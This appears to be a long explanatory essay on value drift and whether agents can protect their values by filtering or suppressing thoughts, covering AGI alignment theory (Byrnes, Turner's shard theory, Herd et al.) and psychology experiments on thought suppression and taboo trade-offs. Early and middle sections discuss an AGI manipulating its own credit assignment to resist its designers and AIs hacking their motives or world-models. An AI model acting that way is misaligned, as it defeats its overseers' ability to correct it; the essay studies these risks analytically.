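Turner, who argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, chooses what to think about when a friend compliments one of his essays. He does not want to become more eager for compliments, so he dwells on the careful thinking that went into the essay, and on a moment when he noticed that he was confused and stopped to check a claim. He says he took up the practice on a hunch and has no tight argument that it changes which thoughts are strengthened. The pleasure of a compliment probably arrives before he starts the exercise, which could be a problem. The exercise might still work if the pleasure returns each time he thinks about the compliment.

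Byrnes regards motivated reasoning as an everyday example of this kind of influence. Suppose someone wants a car they can't afford. Thinking about the monthly payments is unpleasant, so that thought fades, while the pleasant thought that the car is safer than their old one persists and leads to other thoughts in the car's favour. After an hour, the idea of the car has been active alongside many attractive thoughts and few unattractive ones, and its valence may have risen. The person has protected a desire, and perhaps strengthened it, without deciding to, and they might not even want to have that desire.

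An AGI might find all this easier than a person does, because it might be able to edit its value function directly. Even if its software were perfectly secure, which Byrnes doubts anyone could achieve, he thinks it could probably still change its motivation by thinking in ways that manipulated credit assignment. It could also use this ability to resist its designers. Byrnes hopes that early in training an AGI will be too incompetent to interfere with its learning, and that by the time it is competent enough, it will accept correction. He calls the handoff between these stages "terrifying".

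Turner also describes an extreme case in which a villain ties you up and stimulates your brain's reward circuits to turn you into an addict. If you could pretend convincingly enough that you were saving a puppy's life, the reward would strengthen your altruism, because credit assignment can respond only to what is in your mind. Turner doubts that people could fool their own brains this thoroughly, but he thinks an AI might be able to.

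A reader objected that the trick requires the agent to detach its thoughts from reality at the moment the reward arrives. An agent might manage this for a rare event it saw coming. But if everyday life constantly changed its values, the agent would have to pretend all the time and would be useless for anything else.

### What a filter on thoughts needs

A cautious agent might prefer to avoid the dangerous thought. This looks easy in the murder pill example because Gandhi is told what the pill does, he either swallows it or doesn't, and he can live normally without it.

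An agent can rarely tell in advance how a thought will affect its values. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years when it reads a new philosophy book and adopts panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. As it fits its old values to its new picture of the world, it finds that it no longer values human lives over the lives of rocks. Neither the AGI nor its owners could have known from those seven years that this book was different from the others.

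An agent also can't easily tell where a dangerous line of thought begins. Someone who remembers an insult may wonder why it happened, then what they should have said, then how to get even, and no single step looks like a decision to become vengeful. And agents sometimes need to think dangerous thoughts. A doctor has to think about patients dying, and a negotiator has to see the dispute from the other side.

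An agent that wants to filter its thoughts needs a cue that predicts which ones will change its values. Noticing the cue must change those values less than thinking the thought would. The agent must also lose less by avoiding the thought than it expects to lose by thinking it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the last requirement. Suppose considering an idea is worth 5 to an agent, but might change its values in a way it would count as a loss of 100. If the risk of that change is 2%, the expected loss is 2, and the agent gains 3 on average by considering the idea. If the risk is 10%, the expected loss is 10, and the agent does better to avoid the idea. At 5%, considering the idea and avoiding it are equally good.

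The agent needs a cue because it usually doesn't know how risky a particular idea is. Suppose it meets 100 ideas worth 5 each. Ten carry a 10% risk, and the other 90 carry a risk of about 1.1%. The average risk is 2%, so if the agent can't tell the ideas apart, it should consider them all, for an expected gain of 300. If the ten riskier ideas each came with a harmless warning, the agent could skip them and expect a gain of 350.

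The warning would therefore be worth 50. If it carried a tenth of the risk of the idea it warned about, its value would fall to 40, and if it carried half the risk, it would be worth nothing. Real warnings can carry some of this risk. For example, the word "dealer" may itself attract a former cocaine user.

The agent makes these calculations with its current values, so every change in values counts as a loss. The calculations therefore don't establish whether avoiding an idea is wise.

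### Judging a thought without thinking it

To judge whether an idea would change its values, an agent has to represent the idea, which already means partly thinking it. If the agent first checks whether that judgement is safe to make, it has to represent the idea for that check too, and the check would need its own check, so an agent that insisted on a full check before every thought could never start thinking.

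The usual reply is that a category or a warning can be enough for an agent to avoid an idea. A parent can leave a book on the shelf because it is in the nihilism section, without knowing any of its arguments. This takes a belief about nihilist books in general, which may have come from a friend or a review. The parent has still thought about nihilism, but only as Byrnes has thought about cocaine.

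Agents can also reject thoughts without examining them. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues discuss two ways an agent might evaluate what to do next. It can predict the consequences in detail and rate the result, which takes a lot of computation, or it can use a quick learned estimate of how well similar situations have turned out. They think an agent that had to predict a whole future before following each line of thought could be prohibitively slow. They suggest a hybrid that would choose its thoughts by quick estimates and save detailed predictions for actions, such as altering its own motives.

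A quick estimate stops the regress because the agent can make it without any further check. Byrnes's value function works in much the same way, since a thought with a low valence fades. However, the value function can rate a thought only once it is active. This may not matter with a long argument, which the agent can drop after the first few steps, but it could matter a great deal with a single frightening image.

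Quick estimates are also least reliable for new ideas. Byrnes says the value function rates an unfamiliar thought by matching parts of it to older thoughts, a process he calls fraught. A filter built from such estimates would be good at stopping thoughts that resemble earlier mistakes, but would often miss an argument unlike any the agent has met. In the panpsychism example, the AGI would probably have rated the book as harmless reading.

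A person's own desires can also get around a filter. Turner imagines Alice, an atheist who wants to please her religious boyfriend, Rick. If she thought "I'll convert to make Rick happy", her other values would lead her to reject the idea. Instead, she thinks that going to church with him would be respectful, that church is interesting, and that she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. She goes, enjoys it, gradually comes to value religion, and converts.

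Turner suggested that Alice's wish for Rick's approval produced these reasons because they would get past her other values. A reader objected that all her values rely on the same world-model, so her atheism should oppose the disguised plan as strongly as the open one. Turner replied that some planning may happen outside awareness, where not all her values can respond to it, but he was unsure how this would work. Another reader thought Alice had no hidden plan and only combined fragments that each seemed acceptable. On either account, a filter that stopped every thought about converting would not have helped her, because she had no such thought until it was too late.

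### A million small changes

A filter that tests thoughts one at a time can also miss a large change made of many small ones. Suppose each thought about a subject independently moves one of an agent's values up or down by 0.001, with equal probability. The shifts mostly cancel out, but their typical total grows with the square root of the number of thoughts, so after a million thoughts it is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1.

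On the scale used for the cake, a drop of 1 would turn a value of 0.8 into −0.2. About a third of agents would drift by more than 1, up or down. An agent that had 1,000 relevant thoughts a day would take just under three years to have a million.

If the agent's filter stopped only thoughts that would shift a value by 0.05 or more, it would let all of these through. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would stop the agent from thinking about the subject at all.

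The result depends heavily on the assumption that the shifts have no overall direction. If 50.5% went up and 49.5% went down, the average shift would be 0.00001, but a million shifts would add up to 10. A slight bias in what a person reads, or in which thoughts they find pleasant, could therefore matter more than all the random variation.

A pull back towards the original values would limit both the random drift and the drift from the slight lean, which otherwise grow without limit. If each thought also moved the value a thousandth of the way back to the original, the random drift would stay at about 0.02 however long the agent thought, and the lean would add only 0.01.

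The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong any such pull is in people. For a value such as liking cake, real experience provides a pull, because each mouthful corrects the estimate. But it pulls the value towards whatever level the reward function supports, which may differ from the original level. For a commitment that experience rarely tests, such as refusing to kill, the pull would have to come from somewhere else.

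A value may also be steadier if it depends on many concepts. If someone's concern for the poor is the average of 100 associations, and each drifts independently by about 1 unit, the average drifts by only about 0.1. In a real mind the associations would be connected, so one persuasive book could shift many of them together.

### Drift and deliberate change

Herd, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues distinguish goal changes that happen as a side effect of learning from those that an agent makes on purpose. They also separate changes in what the agent wants from changes in how it understands the world. Together, the two distinctions give four types of goal change.

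| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning changes what the agent wants | A person comes to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | Learning changes what a goal refers to | A person decides that cows are pets and should have the same protection |
| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately edits its motives | An AI alters its own reward system |
| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | An AI that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

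The million small shifts were motivation drift, while the AGI's conversion to panpsychism was representation drift. The AGI may still have valued minds as before, but it now believed that rocks had minds. An agent that watched only for changes in how attractive it found things could miss this.

Herd and colleagues consider preventing motivation drift by building an agent with fixed goals. The agent would check each plan directly against those goals, and things that merely predicted success could not become new goals. It would also be less likely to tamper with its motives, because doing so would not serve its current goals.

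But a fixed goal still depends on concepts that keep changing. One of their examples is an AI whose goal is to produce diamonds. Its designers might define a diamond by how its carbon atoms are bonded, and the AI might misapply that definition once it learned about quarks. A goal such as human happiness would be far harder to define.

The chapter suggests that people cope with this better because they let value spread from one concept to another. A Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word may go on helping them after losing their faith, because helping has become valuable to them in its own right. This spreading protects the value, but it also causes motivation drift and makes hacking harder to prevent. A designer who reduces one of these risks therefore increases another, and Herd and colleagues do not claim to know which design is safer.

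A brain-like learner is on the human side of this trade-off. It can lose a belief without losing every value based on that belief, but it can't keep its values fixed, because the process that stabilizes them also keeps changing them.

An agent may not resist deliberate changes to its values very well either. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that would put someone in a permanent state of ecstasy, with none of the drawbacks of drugs. A person who judged the offer by their current goals would refuse it, because the implant would stop them from pursuing those goals. But people have enjoyed new pleasures before, so they may already find the idea of a new pleasure attractive, and their current values could favour the implant.

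This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's indifference to cocaine, which would also be a new pleasure. The wording may explain the difference, since "cocaine" brings warnings to mind and "ecstasy without drawbacks" does not. If so, an agent's resistance to changing its values would depend partly on how it happened to think about the change.

Steering attention can be part of the problem. Herd and colleagues warn that an agent could direct its attention and learning so that its goals appeared fulfilled when they were not. Among several proposals for preventing such motivation hacking, they mention other researchers' rule forbidding any action the agent expected to shift its world-model in a particular direction. The agent could still look for evidence, but not only evidence it knew it would like.

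If we applied this rule to thoughts and values, it would prohibit most motivated reasoning. It would also stop the parent from reading a book they expected to weaken their love for their children. But it would permit each of the million small shifts, since each was as likely to go up as down. So even an agent that always followed the rule could end up with values it would once have rejected.

### Shard theory

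In their shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope are more optimistic that agents can protect their own values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, which become active in particular situations. When a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, a friendship shard forms and influences what the person does in similar situations.

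In Turner's account, value drift occurs when rewards substantially change the balance of power among an agent's shards. An agent that understands this will try to prevent it for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Turner's usual example is a diamond-valuing AI, which would reject any plan it expected to weaken its interest in diamonds. Similarly, people sometimes avoid situations that bring out the worst in them. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away.

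Turner extends the argument to thoughts. Shards influence what an agent chooses to think about next, such as whether to spend another five minutes on a paragraph, just as they influence its other decisions. He uses this to explain why agents do not usually deceive themselves. For example, someone who values time with friends does not look for a daydream so convincing that it feels like company, because they predict that they would end up alone in a room, and their friendship shard does not push them towards that.

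This is a good argument about thoughts that an agent would have to search for. A daydream that perfectly imitates friendship is rare, and most people will never come across one by accident. But ordinary planning and remembering, such as thinking about dinner, can cause value drift even when the agent has no wish to change its values.

The argument also assumes that the agent can predict its own reactions. In another of Turner's examples, someone wants pretzels only when they are near a bag of them. If they don't know this, they will wrongly expect to walk past the bag and leave the house. Predicting how a month of reading would change one's values is much harder than predicting a craving for pretzels, and a person who doesn't foresee the change has no reason to avoid the book.

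An agent's shards may also disagree about which values to protect. Turner's diamond AI has a shard for seeking power as well, which training keeps strengthening because power is useful for many tasks. He expects the other shards to resist this, but how to make sure that the diamond shard survives is one of the open questions he lists in his story. *Value drift threat models* considers an AGI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to be exactly aligned with humans, and argues that this would not make us safe. If the AGI protected its values as a whole, it would also protect the other 999 shards.

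Turner's account of how the diamond AI would keep its values relies mostly on engineering. The AI tests each change on a copy of itself, cancels changes that look bad, and goes back to a saved version if it notices that its values have drifted. These methods address the million small shifts better than a filter could, because the AI can compare its present values with a record of its old ones. But it has to act while it still cares enough about the old values to want them back. People can't restore a saved version of themselves, though diaries and old friends can remind them what they used to care about.

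## What happens when people try not to think about something

Diaries and old friends can help only after a person has changed. Many people also try to control their thoughts directly, for example by pushing away a craving or a grudge. Psychologists have measured how well this works in people, but nobody has measured it in any other brain-like learner.

Most of the experiments recorded how often a thought came back or how well people remembered it. Neither measures value, because someone may think about cigarettes half as often as before and still want one just as much each time. A few also asked people how they felt about the thing they had been keeping out of mind, which is closer to measuring its valence.

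### The white bear

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. For five minutes, half of them tried not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the next five minutes they tried to think of the bear, still ringing the bell. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

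While trying not to think of the bear, students reported it more than once a minute on average. When they were then free to think of it, they reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 for students who began by thinking of it freely. Psychologists call this increase the rebound. The students who had suppressed the thought first also rang the bell faster as their five minutes of free thinking went on, while ringing slowed down in every other period.

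In the recordings, many students decided to think of something else and talked about that. The thought of the bear usually returned when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

Wegner and his colleagues thought the students had accidentally surrounded themselves with reminders. A student who looks at a light switch to avoid thinking of a white bear has connected the two, so the switch may later bring the bear to mind. If so, a single distraction should leave fewer reminders than a dozen. In a second experiment, with 49 students, one group was told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. They thought of the bear about as often as the others while suppressing it, but afterwards they reported it only 21 times, compared with 34 times for students who had suppressed it without the Volkswagen. Students who had started by thinking of the bear reported it 15 times.

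The explanation also implies that the rebound should be weaker in a different room, where fewer things remind people of the thought. Wegner and colleagues suggest this may be why old worries sometimes fade when people travel.

### Checking for a thought keeps it available

Wegner later proposed that suppression involves two processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about. The other checks automatically, with very little effort, for signs of the unwanted thought. To recognise the bear, the checking process has to keep some trace of it ready, so the bear comes to mind easily whenever the search for distractions fails.

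This is a problem for an agent that wants to filter its thoughts. A useful filter needs a warning that affects the agent less than the thought would, but on Wegner's theory the filter itself keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. The search for distractions takes effort and fails before the checking does, so a person who is tired or in pain may run out of distractions while still checking for the thought they want to avoid. This may also be when thinking it would do the most harm.

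Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested the theory by combining 31 studies. In some of them, people had a second demand on their attention while suppressing a thought, such as memorising a string of digits. The researchers compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it:

| When researchers measured the thought | Effect size (positive means suppression backfired) |
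|---|---|
| During suppression, no second demand | −1.38 |
| During suppression, with a second demand | 0.34 |
| Afterwards | 0.19 |

The first figure shows that people trying not to think of something think of it less than people trying to think of it. This comparison makes suppression look very successful because the other group was trying to have the thought. The second figure is surprising because, even with the same comparison, the thought was more available under a second demand to the people avoiding it than to those concentrating on it. Wang and colleagues point out that studies with this result tended to use indirect measures, such as word associations, rather than asking people what they were thinking. So the thought may have been more available without occurring more often.

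The evidence for this well-known rebound is not very strong. The effect of 0.19 is small, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero once Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that this correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. An earlier review, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression: a meta-analysis of controlled studies* (2001), found a small to moderate rebound that was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though few of the studies included such people.

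Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, adds that the difference was in the opposite direction to a rebound in 18% of the cases in the 2001 review and 46% of those in the 2020 one. She concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the rebound in healthy people. Her conclusion seems right for the average person, though it doesn't rule out a rebound in some people or with some thoughts.

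Part of the effect may also come from being ordered not to think about something. *Taming the white bear* reports studies suggesting that people find a thought easier to suppress if they have permission to think it, even with other demands on their attention. Niczyporuk also discusses the theory that people notice the bear coming back and conclude that they must want to think about it. This hardly matters for a white bear, but someone who keeps thinking of cigarettes might decide that their craving is stronger than they had realised, and that belief could affect what they do next.

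Even a strong rebound would not show that suppression changes values. A returning thought can train the value function only if it produces a prediction error, and the experiments counted thoughts of bears but did not measure whether people came to like bears more. If a craving for a cigarette returns twenty times, each return is another chance to learn, but the learning could raise or lower the cigarette's value, depending on whether the person enjoys imagining it more or less than expected.

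### Stopping a memory at its cue

In 2001, Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced a different test, the think/no-think task. People first learn several dozen pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple". The experimenter then shows them the first word of a pair for a few seconds. They try to recall the second word for some pairs and to keep it out of mind for others. A third set of pairs doesn't appear at this stage. Finally, in a surprise test, people try to remember the second word of every pair.

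They usually remember the suppressed words less well than the words from the third set, which they neither practised nor suppressed. This happens even when the experimenter pays them for each correct answer, so they are probably not just withholding words. Brain scans show activity in the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and reduced activity in the hippocampus, which is important for recalling memories.

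The effect is small too. Stramaccia and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 studies and estimated it at 0.28 in healthy people and lower in people who were anxious or depressed. *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, a larger review, covers 500 effects from 120 studies, and Wolsink and colleagues (2026) summarise its estimates as roughly 0.20 to 0.40. Anderson co-wrote the larger review, so confirmation from other groups is valuable, but they have not always found the effect. *Suppression induced forgetting* reports a preregistered online replication with 150 people, in which the effect was 0.03 on one memory test and 0.06 on another, and suggests that the online format may have contributed. A registered replication at many sites is under way.

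The forgetting is therefore not much larger than the rebound before correction, but it has held up better across studies. Niczyporuk gives the forgetting more weight for this reason and because a memory test depends less on what people choose to report.

Forgetting "maple" doesn't change how much a person likes syrup, so this task alone isn't evidence about values. A version that uses people's own fears is more relevant.

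### Suppressing a feared future

People build imagined futures partly from pieces of memory. Roland Benoit reasoned that people might be able to suppress those pieces too. In two studies reported in *Reducing future fears by suppressing the brain mechanisms underlying episodic simulation* (Benoit, Davies and Anderson, 2016), people listed upsetting events they feared might happen to them. When they then saw reminders of these events, they repeatedly imagined some and suppressed others.

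People later forgot details of the events they had suppressed and felt less apprehensive about them. Suppression also reduced activity in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that had been more active when people imagined someone they liked. According to *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, a guide for researchers, people with a larger reduction in ventromedial prefrontal activity forgot more details.

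In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) turned the task into a three-day course, which they taught by video call to 120 adults in 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant listed 20 fears, 20 hopes and 36 neutral events, such as routine errands, and chose a reminder word for each. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.

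On each trial, the reminder appeared for four seconds. Participants had to recognise the event it referred to, then stop themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each of eight events. Eight similar events, which they had listed but did not practise suppressing, served as a baseline.

Straight after training, suppressed events were less vivid and harder to recall than before, and these changes were larger than for baseline events. People's feelings about the suppressed events had also weakened more, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). There was no sign of a rebound. Six of the 61 people found their suppressed fears more vivid afterwards, and five found their baseline fears more vivid. Fifteen felt more anxious about their suppressed fears, and the same number felt more anxious about their baseline fears.

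Three months later, the suppressed fears were still less vivid and less upsetting than before the course, but so were the fears people hadn't suppressed. The course therefore had no detectable lasting effect on the value of the suppressed fears beyond the general decline. Some of the feared events may have stopped being a threat.

The fall in vividness may explain why suppressed fears had weakened more than baseline ones immediately after training. People whose fears became less vivid also tended to find them less frightening. If an imagined job interview no longer includes the interviewer's sneer, the thought may feel milder even though the person's value function still assigns a sneer the same low value. At three months, people recalled the suppressed events no worse than the baseline ones, and the extra drop in fear had also disappeared.

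Immediately after training, overall mental health had improved more in people who had suppressed fears than in those who had suppressed neutral events (p = 0.045). At three months, the two groups no longer differed on the overall measure, but only the group that had suppressed fears was still less depressed than before training. That group also did better on depression in an analysis over all three time points, but depression was the only measure for which that analysis worked.

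The control group accounted for several alternative explanations, such as attention from an experimenter and practice at suppression itself, but it may not fully account for people's expectations. Someone who spends three days learning to suppress a dreaded image has more reason to expect to feel better than someone who learns to stop thinking about an errand, and the results depend heavily on how people said they felt.

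People with more anxiety at the start improved the most, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that anxious people do worse on the think/no-think task. Mamat and Anderson suggest that many anxious people can suppress thoughts but don't try, perhaps because they believe it can't work. Most participants (73%) were surprised by how well they could suppress thoughts. This explanation is plausible, but only 11 people in the group that suppressed fears had scores indicating likely post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a traumatic event keep intruding.

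After three months, 82% of participants said they had kept suppressing the fears they had practised with, and people who used the technique more had improved more. So some of the lasting benefit may come from people continuing to steer their attention, without any stored change in value. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) argues that clinicians could offer suppression training as one option. *Neural correlates of suppressing and imagining future threat* (2025) adds that how well it works depends on how stressed a person is.

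People on the course also practised imagining future events. Those who imagined their hopes found them more vivid and more joyful afterwards, as we would expect from the experiments on cafés and acquaintances. But their mental health improved no more than that of people who imagined neutral events.

### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

A person trying not to think of a white bear has to remember the instruction, which mentions the bear. Anderson and a colleague regard this as the white-bear task's biggest flaw. In the think/no-think task, people first learn pairs of words. The screen then shows only one word of a pair, such as "waffle", and the person has to keep the other word out of mind.

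But this can't be the whole explanation. Mamat and Anderson's participants had to recognise each fear before they suppressed it, so they knew what they were avoiding. Niczyporuk points out that people in white-bear experiments also suppress thoughts of the bear fairly well at first, even though they have just read its name.

The tasks differ in other ways. People in a white-bear experiment watch for one thought for several minutes, while people in a think/no-think experiment block about a dozen thoughts for a few seconds each. The first task usually ends with permission to think about the bear, and the second with a memory test. If the rebound is mostly an artefact of which studies get published, there is less disagreement between the two sets of results to explain.

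An agent that wants to filter its thoughts can block a thought more easily when a known reminder appears than when anything might prompt it. It needs to check only briefly, when the reminder appears, but it has to know the reminder in advance. In some think/no-think experiments, the final test uses a new clue, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for "roach". People usually still show some forgetting, but the effect is less reliable. Someone who has practised blocking thoughts of an interview when they see the word "interview" may be less protected when a colleague's new suit reminds them of it.

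Blocking also weakens people's memory of unrelated things they saw close to a moment of suppression, an effect Niczyporuk calls an "amnesic shadow". A filter that worked perfectly on its target could still make the agent lose some of what it was learning at the time.

### What a blocked thought can teach

The temporal-difference rule suggests that blocking a feared thought could change the value of its reminder without changing the value of the thought itself. Suppose imagining a humiliating interview has a value of −0.6, and the word "interview" has a value of −0.54 because it leads to that image. If the person stops at the word and the next thought has a value of 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.54), or 0.54. With a learning rate of 0.1, the word's value rises to −0.49 after one repetition and to about −0.01 after 36. The imagined humiliation still has a value of −0.6 because the person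 never reached it.

Byrnes's version may lead to a different answer, because he thinks the brain briefly stops learning when the subject changes for an irrelevant reason. If a deliberate interruption counts as such a change, the word would keep its old value, and the person would have postponed the fear without learning anything.

Mamat and Anderson's results don't settle this, because the researchers asked people how they felt about the events, not the reminder words. They do suggest that their training used some of the brain circuits through which fears fade. Participants faced each reminder for a total of nearly two and a half minutes, and nothing bad happened. In that respect, the training was somewhat like therapies that ask people to confront what they fear.

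### Looking away, reinterpreting and staying away

Someone who wants to resist a cake can look away from it, think about it differently or take a route home that doesn't pass the bakery. Each method gives the value function something different to learn from.

Looking away replaces one thought with another, as the red Volkswagen did. In think/no-think experiments, people can also forget a word by thinking of a substitute, and this sometimes helps those who can't suppress the word directly. Therapists use similar methods for rumination, the habit of going over the same distressing thoughts. Some patients decide in advance what they will think about when they notice a warning sign. Others postpone their worrying to a set time and place. If the substitute thought holds a person's attention, the thought of the cake is no longer active, so the cake should keep whatever value it had.

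Reinterpretation, which therapists call reappraisal, keeps the cake in mind but adds other concepts to it, such as how sickly it was last time. In Byrnes's model, valence belongs to the whole thought, so the added concepts can make the cake less attractive straight away. Reinterpretation should also change the cake's value for next time more effectively than looking away does, because only active concepts can receive credit. Niczyporuk reports a suggestion that reappraisal depends partly on suppression, because a person has to hold back the old interpretation while forming a new one.

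Taking another route home avoids the struggle, and the person can choose the route before the smell of baking makes cake attractive. The studies with a second demand on attention give a reason to act early, since someone who reaches the bakery tired may be unable to think of a distraction. Niczyporuk does not count taking another route as thought suppression, and the experiments on bears and word pairs did not test it. It does not change the value of cake, so a person who later has to walk past the bakery may be as tempted as ever.

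There is little evidence on how suppression affects real temptations. Nosen and Woody, whose research Niczyporuk reviews, studied people who had tried to quit smoking. Those who had failed reported more unwanted thoughts about smoking than those who had succeeded, but the two groups did not differ in how much they tried to suppress them. Strong cravings could cause both the thoughts and the failure, so we can't tell from this study whether suppression helped.

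This problem affects much of the research that attributes mental illness to suppression. The most widely used questionnaire on the subject covers both trying to suppress thoughts and having unwanted thoughts. When researchers score the two separately, anxiety and depression correlate mostly with having unwanted thoughts.

### Why avoidance can keep a fear alive

Suppose a man is afraid of dogs, the thought of meeting one has a value of −0.6, and every dog he meets is harmless. If his body calms down each time, and the calm has a value of 0, then in Byrnes's version the first meeting raises the thought's value to −0.54, and ten meetings raise it to about −0.21. If he walks only where there are no dogs, the value stays at −0.6, and he may take his safety as proof that his precautions work.

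Exposure therapy works on this principle. It gives the emotional reaction time to subside, as Burns's did on the ladder, and lets the patient find out whether the fear is accurate. Avoiding a painful memory may also keep a person from connecting it with when and where it happened, so the memory continues to feel like a present danger.

The treatment results are much stronger evidence than anything from the white-bear task. Niczyporuk cites research showing that exposure is effective for generalised anxiety disorder, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and PTSD, and clinical guidelines recommend it as a first choice for OCD and PTSD. These studies measured symptoms, which affect patients' lives more than the number of times a thought occurs. Patients could also improve by learning a better way to respond to the old value, so improvement doesn't prove that the value has gone. Exposure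 is distressing. Many patients stop treatment early, and others keep some of their symptoms.

Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, suggests that persistent unwanted thoughts may be better understood as threats inside the mind than as the result of failed suppression. On this view, a person can fear a thought much as they might fear a dog. Avoiding the thought would then prevent them from learning that it can't hurt them.

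However, confronting a memory isn't always best. In the 1980s, some organisations began asking people to talk through a traumatic event immediately afterwards. Studies found that these debriefings were ineffective or even harmful, and the World Health Organization does not recommend them. Playing a visual game such as *Tetris* in the first hours may work better. The game uses mental resources that the brain needs to store the images, and in some clinical studies intrusive memories fell by more than 60%. But a recent replication across several laboratories did not fully support the method. If the brain replays frightening moments soon after they happen, as Byrnes suggests, an early interruption might prevent some learning that would be hard to undo later.

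The case for exposure also assumes that the fear is exaggerated. In experiments that Niczyporuk reviews, Satish and colleagues had people suppress memories of their own actions that they considered immoral. The memories intruded less often, and the bad feelings attached to them weakened. This is closer to Gandhi's situation than a fear of dogs is, because guilt about a theft may help stop someone from stealing again. Weaker guilt does not prove that people became more willing to repeat what they did, but someone trying to protect their values would worry about a change in that direction.

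Niczyporuk thinks that suppressing a thought briefly is safer than suppressing it permanently. Someone facing a hostile accusation might put it out of mind while defending themselves, then come back to it later. If the accusation was false, they have lost nothing by waiting, and if it was true, they can still learn from it and try to repair the damage.

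## When is it reasonable to refuse to consider an idea?

Someone who puts an accusation out of mind during an argument can still consider it the next day. But people refuse to ever consider some questions, such as how much money they would accept for one of their children. According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people find such questions morally offensive, not just confusing.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the values behind these refusals sacred. A community treats a sacred value as infinitely important, so its members are not supposed to trade it for money, or even compare the two. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on forbidden thoughts, two of which tested how people react to such comparisons.

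### Thinking about forbidden trades

In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and forbidden ones, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. They also said how willing they would be to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered this question before reading about the forbidden purchases, and half afterwards.

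On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 4.35 if they answered first and 5.68 if they answered afterwards. Conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. None of them had bought or sold anything forbidden, so thinking about it seems to have been enough to raise the averages. Tetlock and colleagues call this the mere contemplation effect. In either order, libertarians, who thought the auctions were a good idea, averaged about 2, and Marxists averaged a little above 5, but there were only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists.

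In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on hospital equipment and salaries. Readers were angriest when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. They were also more outraged when he saved Johnny after long thought (about 3.4 on a seven-point scale) than when he saved him at once (1.5).

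Other readers learned that Robert had only one liver for two dying boys who both needed it. This time, readers judged him less harshly if he took a long time to decide. Tetlock and colleagues think that hesitating between two lives shows respect for both, while hesitating between a life and a budget shows that he might put a price on the life.

Reading about Robert's hesitation over the money also made people more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. Their willingness averaged 5.3, compared with 4.5 among people who read that he had decided quickly.

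These results look more like people defending their values than changing them, because people moved towards the threatened values. A brain-like learner might also react this way if imagining the sale of a child felt worse than its value function had predicted. But each participant answered only once, soon after reading, so we can't tell from these experiments whether any effect lasted.

Tetlock and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. The list may have convinced students that some people wanted to legalise these sales, which would make the campaign seem more urgent. Johnny's story may have reminded readers that hospitals need more organs. Someone who volunteers for either reason has learned a fact about the world but may have the same values as before.

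The paper makes a stronger claim, that the longer people consider a forbidden trade, the more they damage their moral identity ("To compare is to destroy"). This claim remains untested. The experiment with Robert measured what observers thought of someone who hesitated, but it did not measure whether considering the sale of a child made people care less about children.

Some evidence suggests that people give up these refusals when someone describes the trade differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a forbidden trade once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. In earlier work, he found that people softened their opposition to organ sales if he could convince them that sales would save lives, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that the poor would not have to sell their own out of desperation.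 Such a change could come from learning relevant facts or from falling for clever wording.

### Refusing to imagine

In the last of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 225 students to consider either what-ifs about the life of Jesus or similar ones about ordinary people. In one what-if about Jesus, Joseph did not believe that Mary had conceived through the Holy Ghost, so Jesus grew up without a father and developed a different personality. Christian fundamentalists resisted these suggestions the most, averaging 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for religious moderates. Fundamentalists who read about ordinary people did not especially object to the same reasoning. Those who read about Jesus also expressed stronger intentions to support religious causes.

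Readers of fiction show a similar reluctance, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. A reader who accepts talking animals may refuse to accept a narrator's statement that a father was right to kill his baby because she was a girl. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Gendler argues that such readers are mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine that the killing was right, because they suspect that the author wants them to see the real world in the same way.

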